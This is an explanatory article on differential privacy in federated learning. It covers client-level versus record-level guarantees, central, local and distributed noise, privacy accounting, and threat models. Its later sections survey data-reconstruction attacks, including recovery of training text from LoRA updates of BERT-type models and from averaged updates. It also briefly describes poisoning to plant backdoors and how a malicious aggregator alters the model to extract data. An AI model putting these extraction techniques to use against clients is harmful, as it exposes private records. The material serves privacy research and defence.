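# Client-level versus central differential privacy in federated learning: threat models, robustness and compression

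## Federated learning and differential privacy

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its many owners, called clients, which may be millions of phones or a handful of hospitals. Each client trains the model a little on its own data and sends the resulting change, called an update, to a central server, the aggregator, which combines the updates into a better model. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much anyone can learn about one person, or one client, from the output of a computation. A training system meets that limit by adding random noise, which either the aggregator adds after combining the updates or each client adds before sending its own. This choice affects both whom a client has to trust and how much noise ends up in the model.

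### One training round

A model here is a long list of numbers called parameters. The next-word predictor that Google trained for Spanish-speaking users of its phone keyboard, Gboard, has about 1.3 million of them. Training adjusts the parameters until the predictions improve. Federated learning does this in rounds, and *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) describes a typical round.

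The aggregator first picks some of the available clients and sends them the current parameters. If the clients are phones, it usually picks ones that are idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi. Each chosen client then trains on its own data. It calculates how to change the parameters to reduce the model's errors on a small batch of examples, makes the change, and repeats this for one or more passes over the data. The client's update is its final parameters minus the ones it received. The aggregator averages the updates, leaving out clients that are too slow to answer, and adds the average to the current parameters. The next round starts from these new parameters.

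In federated averaging, the algorithm that McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced along with the name of the field, clients with more data count for more. If client k holds n_k of the round's n examples and sends the update u_k, the parameters w become

w + Σ (n_k / n) · u_k.

The clients in that paper sent back the whole retrained model instead of the difference, but the average comes out the same. For private training, the arithmetic is simplest when every client has the same weight and the aggregator adds up the updates and divides by the number of clients.

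Avent and colleagues give 50 to 5,000 phones per round as typical, and 500 to 10,000 rounds to train one model. When the clients are organisations such as banks or hospitals, there may be two to a hundred of them, and each can take part in every round.

Keeping data on the device does not by itself make it private, because the client computes its update from that data and attackers can sometimes work backwards from the update. McMahan and colleagues note that in a simple model that counts words, the non-zero entries of the update show exactly which words the user typed. The finished model can also leak data, since it may have memorised one person's phone number or card number. McMahan and Thakurta (2022) write in *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees* that federated learning "on its own does not directly tackle this problem".

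### The definition of differential privacy

Take a randomised algorithm M, for instance a whole training run, and two datasets D and D′ that are neighbours, meaning that they differ in one unit: one client's data is in D, say, and missing from D′. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

One client's data can therefore multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, plus a small δ. The bound must also hold with D and D′ swapped, so the same limit applies to leaving the data out. Suppose ε = 1 and the trained keyboard has a 1% probability of suggesting a particular street address if your phone takes no part. If your phone does take part, the probability is at most about 2.7%, plus δ.

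The pair (ε, δ) is the privacy budget, and smaller numbers mean more privacy. There is no agreed threshold for how small they should be. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023) reports that analysts typically choose an ε below 1 for simple statistics but usually accept values up to 10 in deep learning. *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) likewise treats ε = 1 as strong and ε = 10 as reasonable. Taken literally, ε = 10 allows the probability of an outcome to rise by a factor of about 22,000, which is no protection for an outcome that starts at 1%. The defence of such values is that ε bounds the worst case, and that researchers who audit trained models by attacking them tend to find less leakage than the bound permits.

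δ is easiest to understand through a deliberately bad algorithm that, with probability δ for each client, publishes something that could appear only if that client had taken part. With n clients, it exposes δn of them on average, which is why Ponomareva and colleagues repeat the standard advice to keep δ far below 1/n. Google reports the privacy guarantees of its keyboard models at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. The noise that these systems use fails more gradually, since a somewhat looser bound still holds if the bound with a given ε breaks.

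The value of ε depends on what "differ in one unit" means. Neighbouring datasets may differ by adding or removing a client, by setting its contribution to zero, or by replacing its data with any other data. The first two definitions give nearly equivalent guarantees. Replacing a client's data amounts to removing one client and adding another, so a guarantee under this definition is roughly twice as strong at the same ε. Reported privacy budgets are therefore comparable only if they use the same definition.

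### Clipping and Gaussian noise

The amount of noise needed to hide one client depends on how much that client could change the result. The sensitivity is the largest such change over all pairs of neighbouring datasets, measured in Euclidean distance. A sum of raw updates has no finite sensitivity because one client can send an arbitrarily large update.

Clipping fixes this. Before the updates go into the sum, each is shrunk, if necessary, to a length of at most C:

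clip(u) = u · min{1, C / ‖u‖},

where ‖u‖ is the length of u. With C = 1, an update of length 4 keeps its direction but shrinks to a quarter of its size, and an update of length 0.5 passes unchanged. Now removing a client, or setting its update to zero, moves the sum by at most 1. Replacing the client's data can move it by 2, since the update may flip from one direction to the opposite one.

The Gaussian mechanism then adds to every entry of the sum an independent random number from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σC. The factor σ is the noise multiplier. Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning*, give a useful way to picture the result. For a sensitivity of C, telling whether a given client was in the sum is exactly as hard, in the worst case, as looking at one number and deciding whether it came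 from a bell curve centred at 0 or from one centred at 1/σ, both with standard deviation 1. At σ = 1 an observer who starts with even odds can guess right at most 69% of the time. The textbook rule for turning this into a privacy budget, valid for ε below 1, is

σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε,

so ε = 0.5 with δ = 10⁻⁶ needs σ ≈ 10.6. At that level the best possible guess is right about 52% of the time.

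The privacy guarantee does not depend on the number of parameters, because only the noise along the direction of a client's update hides that update. Accuracy does depend on it, because noise is added to every parameter. For example, the Spanish keyboard model has 1.3 million parameters and trains on 6,500 phones per round. With σ = 1 and C = 1, the noise has a length of about 1,140, while the sum of the clipped updates would have a length of 6,500 if they all pointed the same way. Real updates agree far less than that, so the useful part of the sum is much shorter. But doubling the number of phones roughly doubles the useful part without increasing the noise, which is why large populations make private training much easier.

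A low C shrinks large client updates and biases the average against those clients, while a high C requires proportionally more noise. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2023) describes a system that estimates a quantile of the update lengths and uses it to adjust C during training, instead of fixing C by hand.

### Composition, post-processing and groups

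Training releases a noisy sum in every round, and each release leaks some information. Under basic composition, the privacy budgets add up, so steps with budgets (ε₁, δ₁), (ε₂, δ₂) and so on have a total budget of (Σεᵢ, Σδᵢ). This holds even when later steps depend on earlier outputs, as they do in training, where each round starts from the model that the last one produced. But the basic rule is very pessimistic. One hundred rounds at ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶ add up to ε = 50 and δ = 10⁻⁴, which provides no meaningful guarantee.

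No computation on a differentially private output can make it less private, provided the computation does not use the confidential data again. This property, known as immunity to post-processing, holds even against an attacker with unlimited computing power and outside information. It also lets the aggregator divide the noisy sum by the number of clients, feed it to any optimiser, send the new parameters to any number of phones and publish the model, while accounting only for the privacy loss from the noisy sums.

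Group privacy covers several clients at once, such as the phones of one family or one person's phone and tablet. If a mechanism is (ε, δ)-private for one client, then for any k clients together ε grows to kε and δ grows much faster, to k·e^(kε)·δ. Ponomareva and colleagues give an example with records instead of clients, in which a guarantee of ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻²⁴ for one record becomes ε = 40 and δ = 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ for a person with 20 records. They conclude that a designer who wants to protect whole persons should build in that protection directly or allow each person fewer records. The guarantee disappears once the group's δ reaches 1, which happens at about 20 clients if each client has ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰.

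### zCDP, the accounting unit of deployed systems

The pessimism of basic composition comes from keeping only two numbers per round. Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, proposed a different bookkeeping, zero-concentrated differential privacy or zCDP, that suits Gaussian noise exactly. It starts from the privacy loss, which is the logarithm of how much likelier the observed output was under D than under D′. Because the output is random, so is the loss. Under ρ-zCDP the loss must behave, roughly, like a draw from a bell curve with mean ρ and variance 2ρ, or better. Formally, for all neighbours and every α > 1,

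D_α(M(D) ‖ M(D′)) ≤ ρα,

where D_α, the Rényi divergence, measures how different two probability distributions are, with more weight on the most revealing outputs as α grows.

The properties above carry over in simpler form. Adding Gaussian noise to a sum with sensitivity C gives ρ = 1/(2σ²) per round. If neighbours are defined by replacement, the sensitivity is 2C and ρ is four times as high. The ρ values add over rounds, and post-processing does not increase them. For k clients ρ becomes k²ρ, since together they can move the sum k times as far and ρ grows with the square of the distance. *When to spend privacy* (2026) uses the same accounting to study how best to divide a fixed total of ρ over the steps of training, since the accounting determines only which divisions stay within the total.

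To get back to the usual budget, fix a δ and ask which loss the system exceeds with a probability of at most δ. Bun and Steinke show that the loss exceeds ρ + λ with probability at most e^(−λ²/4ρ). Setting this equal to δ and solving for λ gives

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)).

In the example with 100 rounds and σ = 10.6, ρ ≈ 0.00445 for each round and 0.445 for the whole run. At δ = 10⁻⁶, the total converts to ε ≈ 5.4, compared with 50 under basic composition. For a single round, both methods give ε ≈ 0.5. The improvement over many rounds comes entirely from adding up ρ instead of ε. The total ρ grows in proportion to the number of rounds, but the resulting ε at first grows only with the square root of that number.

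Google reports the privacy loss of its keyboard models in this unit. The Spanish model, trained for 2,000 rounds over six days, had ρ = 0.81, and McMahan and Thakurta believed it was the first production neural network trained directly on user data to be announced with a formal privacy guarantee. At δ = 10⁻¹⁰ the formula gives ε ≈ 9.4. Xu and Zhang give 8.9, and the figures differ because the formula is slightly loose and tighter conversions exist. The budget looks less alarming in the two-bell-curve picture, where ρ = 0.81 with Gaussian noise puts the curves about 1.27 standard deviations apart. An observer who starts with even odds would then guess right at most 74% of the time. The value of ε is large because it also has to cover rare outputs that would reveal more.

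Later models did better. Xu and colleagues reported more than twenty models with ρ between 0.2 and 2, and by early 2024 Google had launched over thirty, with ε from 0.994 to 13.69. A Portuguese model for Brazil had the lowest ε. More than 12,000 phones took part in each round of its training, and no phone took part more than twice in 2,000 rounds. Limiting how often each phone takes part matters because a client's privacy loss accumulates only in the rounds to which it contributes.

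McMahan and Thakurta also compare their 0.81 with the 2.63 that the US Census Bureau chose for the 2020 census. The smaller number means a stronger guarantee only if both protect the same kind of unit, and the keyboard's guarantee protects all the data on one device. *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (2025) makes the general point that ε gets most of the attention, but a guarantee also depends on the unit it protects and where the noise is added.

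## Two meanings of "client-level"

Researchers in federated learning use "client-level" to describe both the unit of protection and where the noise is added, which makes the two easy to confuse. Some mean that the guarantee hides everything a client holds, not just one record, such as one patient or one typed sentence. Others mean that the client, rather than the aggregator, adds the noise. A system can have either property without the other.

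Chandrasekaran, Banerjee and colleagues (2024), in *Hierarchical Federated Learning with Privacy*, use "client level" to mean where noise is added. They divide earlier work into methods that add noise at the aggregator, which they call central differential privacy, and methods that add it "at the client level (i.e., local DP or LDP)".

Geyer, Klein and Nabi (2017), in *Differentially Private Federated Learning*, subtitled "A Client Level Perspective", use it for the unit. Their algorithm relies on a trusted central server, the curator, which clips the clients' updates to their median length and adds Gaussian noise to the sum. The finished model should then not reveal whether a given client took part, which protects all of that client's data at once. (The median itself gets no noise, which the authors admit is strictly a privacy violation, though in their view a small one.)

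Only the server adds noise, and it sees every update in the clear. Yet Geyer and colleagues call their method "client sided" differential privacy and title the pseudocode "Client-side differentially private federated optimization", so it is understandable that readers thought clients add the noise.

Both usages are still current. In *Fed-IGTD* (2026), a method for training image classifiers on tabular data from several institutions, "client-level" again means that the guarantee hides whether an institution took part, and the server adds the noise. *Differential Privacy*, a documentation page for the federated learning framework Flower, describes central differential privacy as "also known as user-level DP". That fits the two algorithms the page explains, but the definition of central differential privacy does not require the protected unit to be a user.

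### Neighbouring datasets for each unit

In the definition of differential privacy, the unit of protection affects only which datasets count as neighbours. Two datasets are neighbours under a record-level guarantee if they differ in one record of one client, and under a client-level guarantee if they differ in all the data of one client.

McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017) define the larger unit precisely in *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*. Two datasets are neighbours if one can be formed from the other by adding or removing all of one user's examples. They needed this definition because every typed word counts as an example in language model training, so one person may contribute many thousands of examples and may type the same secret phrase several times.

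Each unit also has variants. *DP-FedSOFIM* (2026) defines record-level neighbours by swapping one record for another, which keeps the size of the client's dataset fixed. Fu, Hong and colleagues (2024), in a review also titled *Differentially Private Federated Learning*, add or remove a record instead. At the client level, *Fed-IGTD* gives the same sensitivity, the clipping bound S, whether a client joins, leaves or arbitrarily changes its update. This is correct for joining and leaving, but an arbitrary change can move the sum by 2S.

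Fu and colleagues point out that local differential privacy has no neighbouring datasets. It requires any two inputs x and x′ to lead to nearly the same distribution of messages, which amounts to ordinary differential privacy for a dataset with a single entry. The unit of protection therefore depends on what counts as the input. If the input is the client's whole update, the message hides all of the client's data and the guarantee is client-level. If the client instead hides each record separately during training, the guarantee is only record-level, although the client adds the noise in both cases.

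A record-level guarantee does not cover whole clients, but a client-level guarantee also covers single records. Xie, Li and colleagues note in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022) that the records get the same ε and δ. This is exact if neighbouring datasets at the client level can differ by any change to one client's data. If they can differ only by adding or removing a client, the safe conversion doubles ε.

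### The four combinations

DP-FedAvg, which McMahan and colleagues published in the same year as Geyer's algorithm, gives a client-level guarantee with noise added at the aggregator. Each client joins a round with a fixed probability and clips its update, and the aggregator adds Gaussian noise to the average.

FedSel is an example of a client-level guarantee with noise added on the client. *Harnessing Sparsification in Federated Learning* (Xu, Zheng and Hua, 2025) describes it in a survey of earlier work. Each client finds the k parameters that its training changed most, picks one of them using a private random procedure, randomises the size of the change and sends the result. The aggregator never receives the exact update.

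InsDP-FedAvg, from Xie and colleagues, adds noise on the client but gives a record-level guarantee. Each client trains with DP-SGD, which at every step computes a gradient (the direction in which to adjust the parameters) for each record in a random batch, clips each gradient and adds noise to their sum. The aggregator only averages the results. Since each record belongs to one client, the ε of the whole run is the largest ε that any client has accumulated, not the sum across clients. Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2020), in *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*, call this arrangement local differential privacy. Their formal definition covers any two inputs, but the algorithm they run protects single records, as they acknowledge.

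The remaining combination, record-level privacy with noise added at the aggregator, is hard to build. An update blends a client's records, so the aggregator cannot clip them one by one. Fu and colleagues conclude that a guarantee over the pooled records of all clients needs a secure third party. Their example is an algorithm by Ruan and colleagues that clips the gradients and generates the noise through secure multiparty computation, in which several parties compute on data that none of them can read. Xu and colleagues describe similar systems in which the parties split their datasets into secret shares and train on those. This is no longer federated learning in the usual sense, where only updates leave the client.

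| | Aggregator adds the noise | Client adds the noise |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee hides one record | Ruan and colleagues' secure DP-SGD, with a cryptographic protocol in the aggregator's place | InsDP-FedAvg (Xie and colleagues) |
| Guarantee hides a client's whole data | DP-FedAvg (McMahan and colleagues); the algorithm of Geyer and colleagues | FedSel |

Some systems fall between the two columns because they add noise on the client without providing strong local differential privacy. Each of K clients can add Gaussian noise with variance σ²C²/K, so that the sum has the variance σ²C² that a trusted aggregator would add. Fu and colleagues observe that each message alone then has only weak local protection, and that the designers intend a client-level guarantee for the sum. If secure aggregation hides the individual messages, this is distributed differential privacy. Without it, the aggregator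 receives updates with little noise, and clients have to trust it much as they would if it added the noise itself.

From here on, "client-level" and "record-level" refer only to whose data the guarantee hides, while "central", "local" and "distributed" refer to where the noise comes from. Other papers use "instance-level", "sample-level" or "example-level" for record-level. "User-level" usually means client-level, but the two are equivalent only when each client has one user and each user has one client.

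### Phones, hospitals and people with three devices

In the simplest case, each client is a phone with one owner, so a client-level guarantee covers everything that person has typed. A record-level guarantee would hide any one message but could still expose a home address that appears in forty of them.

If a client is a hospital that holds the records of 10,000 patients, a client-level guarantee hides whether the hospital took part, which may already be public. Patients care about their own records. *On Privacy and Personalization in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (2022) covers this setting, where the clients are organisations ("silos"), and gives several reasons why client-level guarantees suit it less well. For example, existing methods often set the same privacy target for organisations that may operate under different laws, and the guarantees may be stricter than necessary when each organisation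 has a large dataset. The paper proposes a record-level guarantee with a separate budget (ε_k, δ_k) for each silo k.

The stricter guarantee lowers accuracy, especially when there are few clients. Geyer and colleagues tested their algorithm on handwritten digits, giving each client 600 images that usually covered only two of the ten digits. Without privacy, 100 clients reached 97% accuracy. With a client-level ε of 8, accuracy was 78% for 100 clients, 92% for 1,000 and 96% for 10,000. The larger groups reused the same images, so the improvement came from spreading the noise over more clients. With 100 clients, the privacy budget ran out after 11 rounds, compared with 380 rounds of training without privacy.

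A group of hospitals usually has at most about a hundred members, which puts it at the unfavorable end of this range. Geyer and colleagues still recommend their method to hospitals, arguing that several hundred of them could learn together and that the joint model outperforms any model a client could train alone. The method may make sense if a hospital needs to hide its participation, but most of the noise is unnecessary if the aim is to protect patients.

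A record-level guarantee does not hide facts about the hospital as a whole, such as how common a disease is among its patients. Naseri and colleagues found that record-level noise did not stop attackers from inferring such properties of a client's data. The guarantee also protects a patient fully only if all of that patient's scans and visits count as one record.

Client-level protection is too narrow for a person with a phone, a tablet and a work phone. If all three take part in training Google's Spanish keyboard model, ρ rises ninefold, from 0.81 to 7.29, and ε at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ rises from 9.4 to about 33. An observer who starts with even odds could then guess correctly whether the person took part as much as 97% of the time, compared with 74% for a single device. These figures assume the worst case, in which all three updates point the same way, because a guarantee has to cover it.

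The same problem arises when one patient has records at three hospitals. *ULDP-FL* (2023) addresses it by clipping and weighting each person's contributions so that the guarantee covers their records across all silos. This avoids the group-privacy conversion, whose guarantee quickly becomes useless as the groups grow.

### Converting a record-level ε to a client-level one

Suppose a client holds k records and the training run is (ε, δ)-private for each of them. In the form that Xie and colleagues use, group privacy gives the whole client a guarantee of

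(kε, δ · (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)).

A record-level guarantee of ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁹ is very strict by the standards of machine learning. With Gaussian noise, zCDP gives a better conversion, starting from ρ ≈ 0.00012 for one record and keeping δ at 10⁻⁹.

| Records per client | ε, basic formula | δ, basic formula | ε through zCDP, at δ = 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.0 |
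| 100 | 10 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 11 |
| 200 | 20 | above 1 | 25 |
| 600 | 60 | above 1 | 103 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | above 1 | 13,000 |

The converted guarantee is still good for ten records. Under the basic formula it becomes meaningless at about 185 records, where δ reaches 1. The guarantee in the zCDP column never formally fails, but at 200 records it already allows the probability of an outcome to grow by a factor of tens of billions. The converted number is useless for a client with 600 records, as in Geyer's experiment, or for the hospital.

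Actual leakage may be much lower, because a client's records rarely all push the model in the same direction. But the records of someone who types the same password every day nearly do, so designers must allow for the worst case. McMahan and colleagues rejected the conversion for this reason, calling its privacy loss "prohibitive", and clipped whole updates instead. On a public dataset with 763,430 users, they reached a client-level ε of 4.6 at δ = 10⁻⁹ with the same 17.5% next-word accuracy as a model trained without privacy. This took about 60 times as much computation, mainly because each round used 5,000 users on average instead of 100.

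### Why equal values of ε are not equal protection

Two systems that both report ε = 2 can protect different things from different people, so neither is simply more private. In one, the aggregator adds noise to hide each hospital's entire contribution. Outsiders who study the model learn little about any hospital, but the aggregator sees every hospital's update. In the other, each hospital runs DP-SGD, so even the aggregator learns little about any one patient, though it can learn a good deal about the hospital.

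Cyffers (2025), in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, illustrates this with a single algorithm in which clients exchange messages with a server. An analyst can calculate ε per user or per record, and for either the messages the server receives or only the models it releases, which gives four values for the same training run with the same noise. The per-record ε is much smaller than the per-user ε, and considering only the released models reduces ε further, by a factor of roughly √n for n clients.

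Experiments that compare the two kinds of noise can mislead in the same way. Naseri and colleagues ran membership inference attacks, which try to determine whether a given record was in the training data, on models trained by four clients. On one set of images, noise added by the clients with ε = 8.6 cut the attack's accuracy from 75% to 55%, and noise added by the server with ε = 5.8 cut it to 52%, where guessing gives 50%. The attacker has the same task each time, so the accuracies can be compared directly, but the ε values can't, because 8.6 is for one record and 5.8 is for everything a participant holds. By group privacy, the record-level 8.6 becomes 86 for a participant with only ten records, so the difference between the two guarantees is much larger than the difference between 8.6 and 5.8.

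Cyffers worries that this gives researchers who compete on small values of ε an incentive to choose a smaller unit or assume a trusted server, which lowers ε without making anyone's data safer. She therefore recommends that reviewers look harder at what counts as a neighbouring dataset, and at which outputs the guarantee covers, than at the value of ε.

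## Threat models: who could misuse the updates

A privacy guarantee covers specific outputs, and different people see different outputs. Someone who downloads the finished model sees much less than the company that collects the updates, so the same noise can protect a client from the downloader but not from the company. Avent and colleagues describe a system with one ε for the server's administrator and a smaller ε′ for the analysts, who receive only the results. The administrator's ε may depend on a condition, such as the administrator controlling at most a fraction γ of the clients. If the condition fails, only a weaker guarantee, ε₀, applies.

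### Readers, writers and two senses of "robust"

Some attackers on federated learning try to learn private data from the updates or the model. Others try to change the model, for example by training on mislabelled data or altering an update before sending it. This second kind of attack, called poisoning, can make the model worse at everything or plant a backdoor, a bad behaviour that appears only on chosen inputs. *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) similarly divides attacks into those that harm privacy and those that harm the model's usefulness.

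"Robust" can describe a privacy guarantee that survives a dishonest aggregator or a model that survives dishonest clients. Local noise provides the first kind of robustness by construction, because the client randomises its message before anyone else sees it, but it does not guarantee the second. The two can conflict, since an aggregator that sees every update in the clear can discard the ones that look wrong but can also inspect the rest for private information.

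A participant can both read updates and send false ones. *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* (2025) examines attackers who send false updates to reconstruct training data more accurately. The targets were small image classifiers trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. When an attacker only read updates, its reconstructions generally got worse as training went on, which fits the theory that a better-trained model is harder to invert. Three kinds of poisoning slowed training and kept the reconstruction error lower. Reversing the sign of the updates did the most damage to the model and also tended to give the most accurate reconstructions.

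### Five readers and what they see

End users see only the finished model, though a phone deployment may have hundreds of millions of them. Avent and colleagues note that someone with partial control of a phone can query the model, while someone with full control can copy its parameters. The company's engineers may see more than the public because they compare several versions from several training runs, and the privacy accounting has to cover every version they see.

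Another client receives the current model at the start of each round it joins. It can subtract one round's model from the next to get the average update, then remove its own contribution to get the average of everyone else's updates. In a federation of two hospitals, that average is the other hospital's full update.

An honest-but-curious aggregator receives every client's update in every round it runs. It follows the protocol, so the clients have nothing to notice.

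A malicious aggregator also chooses the model that clients train. It can alter this model so that their updates reveal more about their data, or send a specially altered version to one client whose data it wants.

A thief or a court can obtain whatever the aggregator has kept. Avent and colleagues point out that the aggregator needs to hold each update only briefly. If it then deletes the updates, its records contain models and perhaps a list of participants. If it keeps them, for example for debugging, the thief sees as much as an honest-but-curious aggregator did over the same rounds. If a court can order the operator to start keeping updates, deletion protects only past rounds.

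The table shows whose view each arrangement covers. "No" means that there is no guarantee, although an attack may still fail.

| Reader | No noise | Central | Local | Distributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User of the finished model | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Another client | No | Yes, if the aggregator adds the noise before it sends the model back | Yes | Yes, slightly weakened |
| Honest-but-curious aggregator | No | No | Yes | Yes, while secure aggregation works |
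| Malicious aggregator | No | No | Yes | Only if secure aggregation withstands it and enough clients are honest |
| Thief or court with the aggregator's records | No | Only if the aggregator kept no updates or noiseless sums | Yes | Yes, if the records hold only noisy sums |

Under central differential privacy, clients can safely send raw information to a trusted server. But Zhang, Nakada and Zhang (2024) explain in *Differentially Private Federated Learning* that what the server sends back must also be private, or the clients can learn about one another. Adding noise only to the final model would protect clients from the public but not from other participants.

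Local noise protects a client's update against every reader, because anything done with the update after the client sends it is post-processing. OpenDP, an open-source differential privacy project, adds that the protection holds even if someone intercepts the data in transit. But the client must actually run the code that clips its update and adds the noise, and it must refuse to take part once it has used up its privacy budget, since a malicious aggregator could otherwise keep requesting updates. A hospital can check its own software, but a phone owner usually runs an app written by the company that operates the aggregator, and so still trusts that company to some extent.

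Distributed noise protects less when clients collude, because each client knows the noise it added. A reader who controls a fraction γ of the clients can subtract their noise, which leaves a variance of (1 − γ)σ²C² in the sum and raises ρ by a factor of 1/(1 − γ). One curious client among 100 raises ρ by about 1%. ρ doubles if half the clients collude and is 100 times as high if 99 of 100 do.

### Images: a danger that shrank under realistic training

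Most of the evidence on unprotected updates concerns reconstruction, where the attacker searches for data that would have produced the update it received. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, reported recovering images pixel for pixel and text token for token (a token is a word or part of one). Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020), in *Inverting Gradients*, recovered high-resolution images from trained deep networks and argued that averaging over several images or training steps does not protect users. *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2021) reported that such attacks had worked on batches of up to 100 examples.

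These attackers often had information that a real aggregator may lack. *SoK: On Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2024) sorts the assumptions in the literature into six levels, from what every aggregator has, such as the model and the update, up to active tampering with the model. The levels in between involve knowledge of what the client's data look like, its training settings, and its batch-normalisation statistics, which are averages that some networks compute over each batch. Clients do not have to send any of these. *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?* (Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues, 2022) had already found published attacks impractical for medical images when clients update those statistics during training, but then presented one that worked in that case.

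The number of training steps on the client also strongly affects how well an attacker can reconstruct its data. Many experiments let the client take one step on one batch, so its update is a single gradient instead of the total of many steps. Du and colleagues attacked clients that each held four colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels. They scored the reconstructed images with LPIPS, which measures how different two images look (0 means identical), and they regard an image as unrecognisable above 0.1. One standard attack scored 0.019 after one local step, 0.12 after two and 0.25 after eight. A client with thousands of examples would take far more than eight steps.

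Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* with another measure, SSIM, on which 1 means identical. For clients that trained for one to five passes over their data, reconstructions scored between 0.30 and 0.53 when the attacker knew the client's exact training settings and could imitate them, and between 0.13 and 0.23 when the attacker treated the update as a single gradient.

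Larger images and batches also make reconstruction harder. Du and colleagues found that attacks worked well on images smaller than 64 × 64 pixels in batches of fewer than 30, and poorly above those sizes. One reason is that the gradient cannot uniquely identify every possible batch if a batch contains more numbers than the model has parameters. A 224 × 224 colour image consists of 150,528 numbers and ResNet-18, a common small image network, has about 11.7 million parameters, so the limit is about 78 images. Du and colleagues put the practical limit much lower. But real photographs are a tiny fraction of all possible pixel patterns, so an attacker who knows what photographs look like can do better than the parameter count suggests.

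That kind of prior knowledge can also make an attack look more successful than it is. Guo and colleagues replaced the client's gradient with random noise in an attack that uses a pretrained image generator. The generator still produced plausible pictures of the right kind of object, because the attacker already had the labels. Du and colleagues found a similar weakness. Their attacks reproduced the outline of a clock but not the time it showed, and the background of a picture but not its numbers or text, which are often what someone would want to keep secret.

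*Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) reports the most favourable test for modern networks. An honest-but-curious aggregator had nearly ideal conditions for an attack, because the client trained on one image for one step and the label was known. Of five recent image classifiers at 224 × 224 pixels, only Swin-T leaked a partly recognisable picture, and adding a second image to the batch reduced that to noise. Three object detectors leaked nothing useful when trained in the normal way. Small design choices mattered more than the age of the model. Two versions of ResNet-18 that differed only in the order of operations inside each block gave opposite results.

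These are good reasons to think that an honest-but-curious aggregator would have trouble recovering photographs from a large, well-configured system, but they offer a hospital less reassurance. Valadi and colleagues tested one target per setting and excluded attackers with learned knowledge of what the data look like, though they cite an earlier attack, GradViT, that used such knowledge to reconstruct 224 × 224 images from vision transformers. They also warn that common medical set-ups, with small networks and low resolution, resemble the ones they found vulnerable.

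Their paper also describes a Swedish pilot that shows how much such judgments can matter. Two healthcare providers trained a joint model to predict which heart-failure patients would be readmitted. The Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection concluded that the model weights might contain sensitive information that the other participant could reconstruct, and the project was not extended. The data were tables of patient records, which none of the image results cover.

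An update may be harmful even if an attacker fails to reconstruct an image from it. Membership inference is a much easier task, and the attacks by Naseri and colleagues did far better than guessing on one image dataset when no noise was added. If a hospital trains only on cancer patients' records, learning that someone's record was in the training data reveals their diagnosis. Valadi and colleagues explicitly leave open the question of this subtler leakage.

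### Text: recovery from single and averaged updates

For text, by contrast, the threat of reconstruction now looks more serious. In 2024 Du and colleagues thought it was limited for language models, but two papers from 2026 make that view hard to maintain.

*MineGrad* (2026) tests clients that fine-tune a language model with LoRA, which leaves the original model fixed and trains only small added matrices. With 100 simulated users and four versions of the language models BERT and RoBERTa, the aggregator recovered the training text almost perfectly from individual updates, even though clients send far fewer numbers than in full fine-tuning. The scores for overlap with the original text were at or near the maximum of 1 on every model and dataset. For images, Guo and colleagues had found that LoRA updates revealed small pictures but not large ones.

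An attacker may not need individual updates. In *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026), the attacker is an ordinary client that follows the protocol and sees only the average update. In one test, four other clients had each trained a 160-million-parameter model on 32 short film-review sentences. The attacker recovered 100 of the 128 sentences word for word and output no incorrect ones. Across all the tests, which also used emails, medical text and models of up to 6 billion parameters, the attacker recovered up to 80% of the sentences from averages on which earlier attacks had failed.

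Changing the number of local steps and the learning rate made no difference to the attack in 20 configurations, so the usual reassurance from image experiments does not apply here. Clipping made no difference either, as expected, because it shortens an update without changing its direction. Gaussian noise reduced the number of exactly recovered sentences to zero at every level that Shrikanth and colleagues tried. This is encouraging, but it shows only that this attack failed, and someone might still learn something from a sentence with one wrong word.

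The attack's difficulty depends largely on how many sentences the average covers, whether they come from many clients or from a few clients with large batches. Recovery fell to around 40% at 512 sentences and approached zero in the largest aggregates. The attack also worked best on one family of language models, and its precision dropped for longer sentences. If each of the 6,500 phones in a round of Google's Spanish keyboard training contributed only 50 tokens, the average would cover 325,000 tokens, about five times as many as the largest aggregate in the paper. The attack is a real concern for a handful of law firms or hospitals that fine-tune a language model together, and hiding individual updates from the aggregator would not help them because the attacker works from the average.

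### How much better a malicious aggregator does

Most of the obstacles above disappear if the aggregator can alter the model. Guo and colleagues tested an attack that inserts an extra layer at the front of the network so that each image leaves its own trace in the update. It recovered 60 or 61 images exactly from batches of 64, even at 224 × 224 pixels. Another attack changes only the parameters and makes one image dominate the update, so large batches and many local steps offer little protection.

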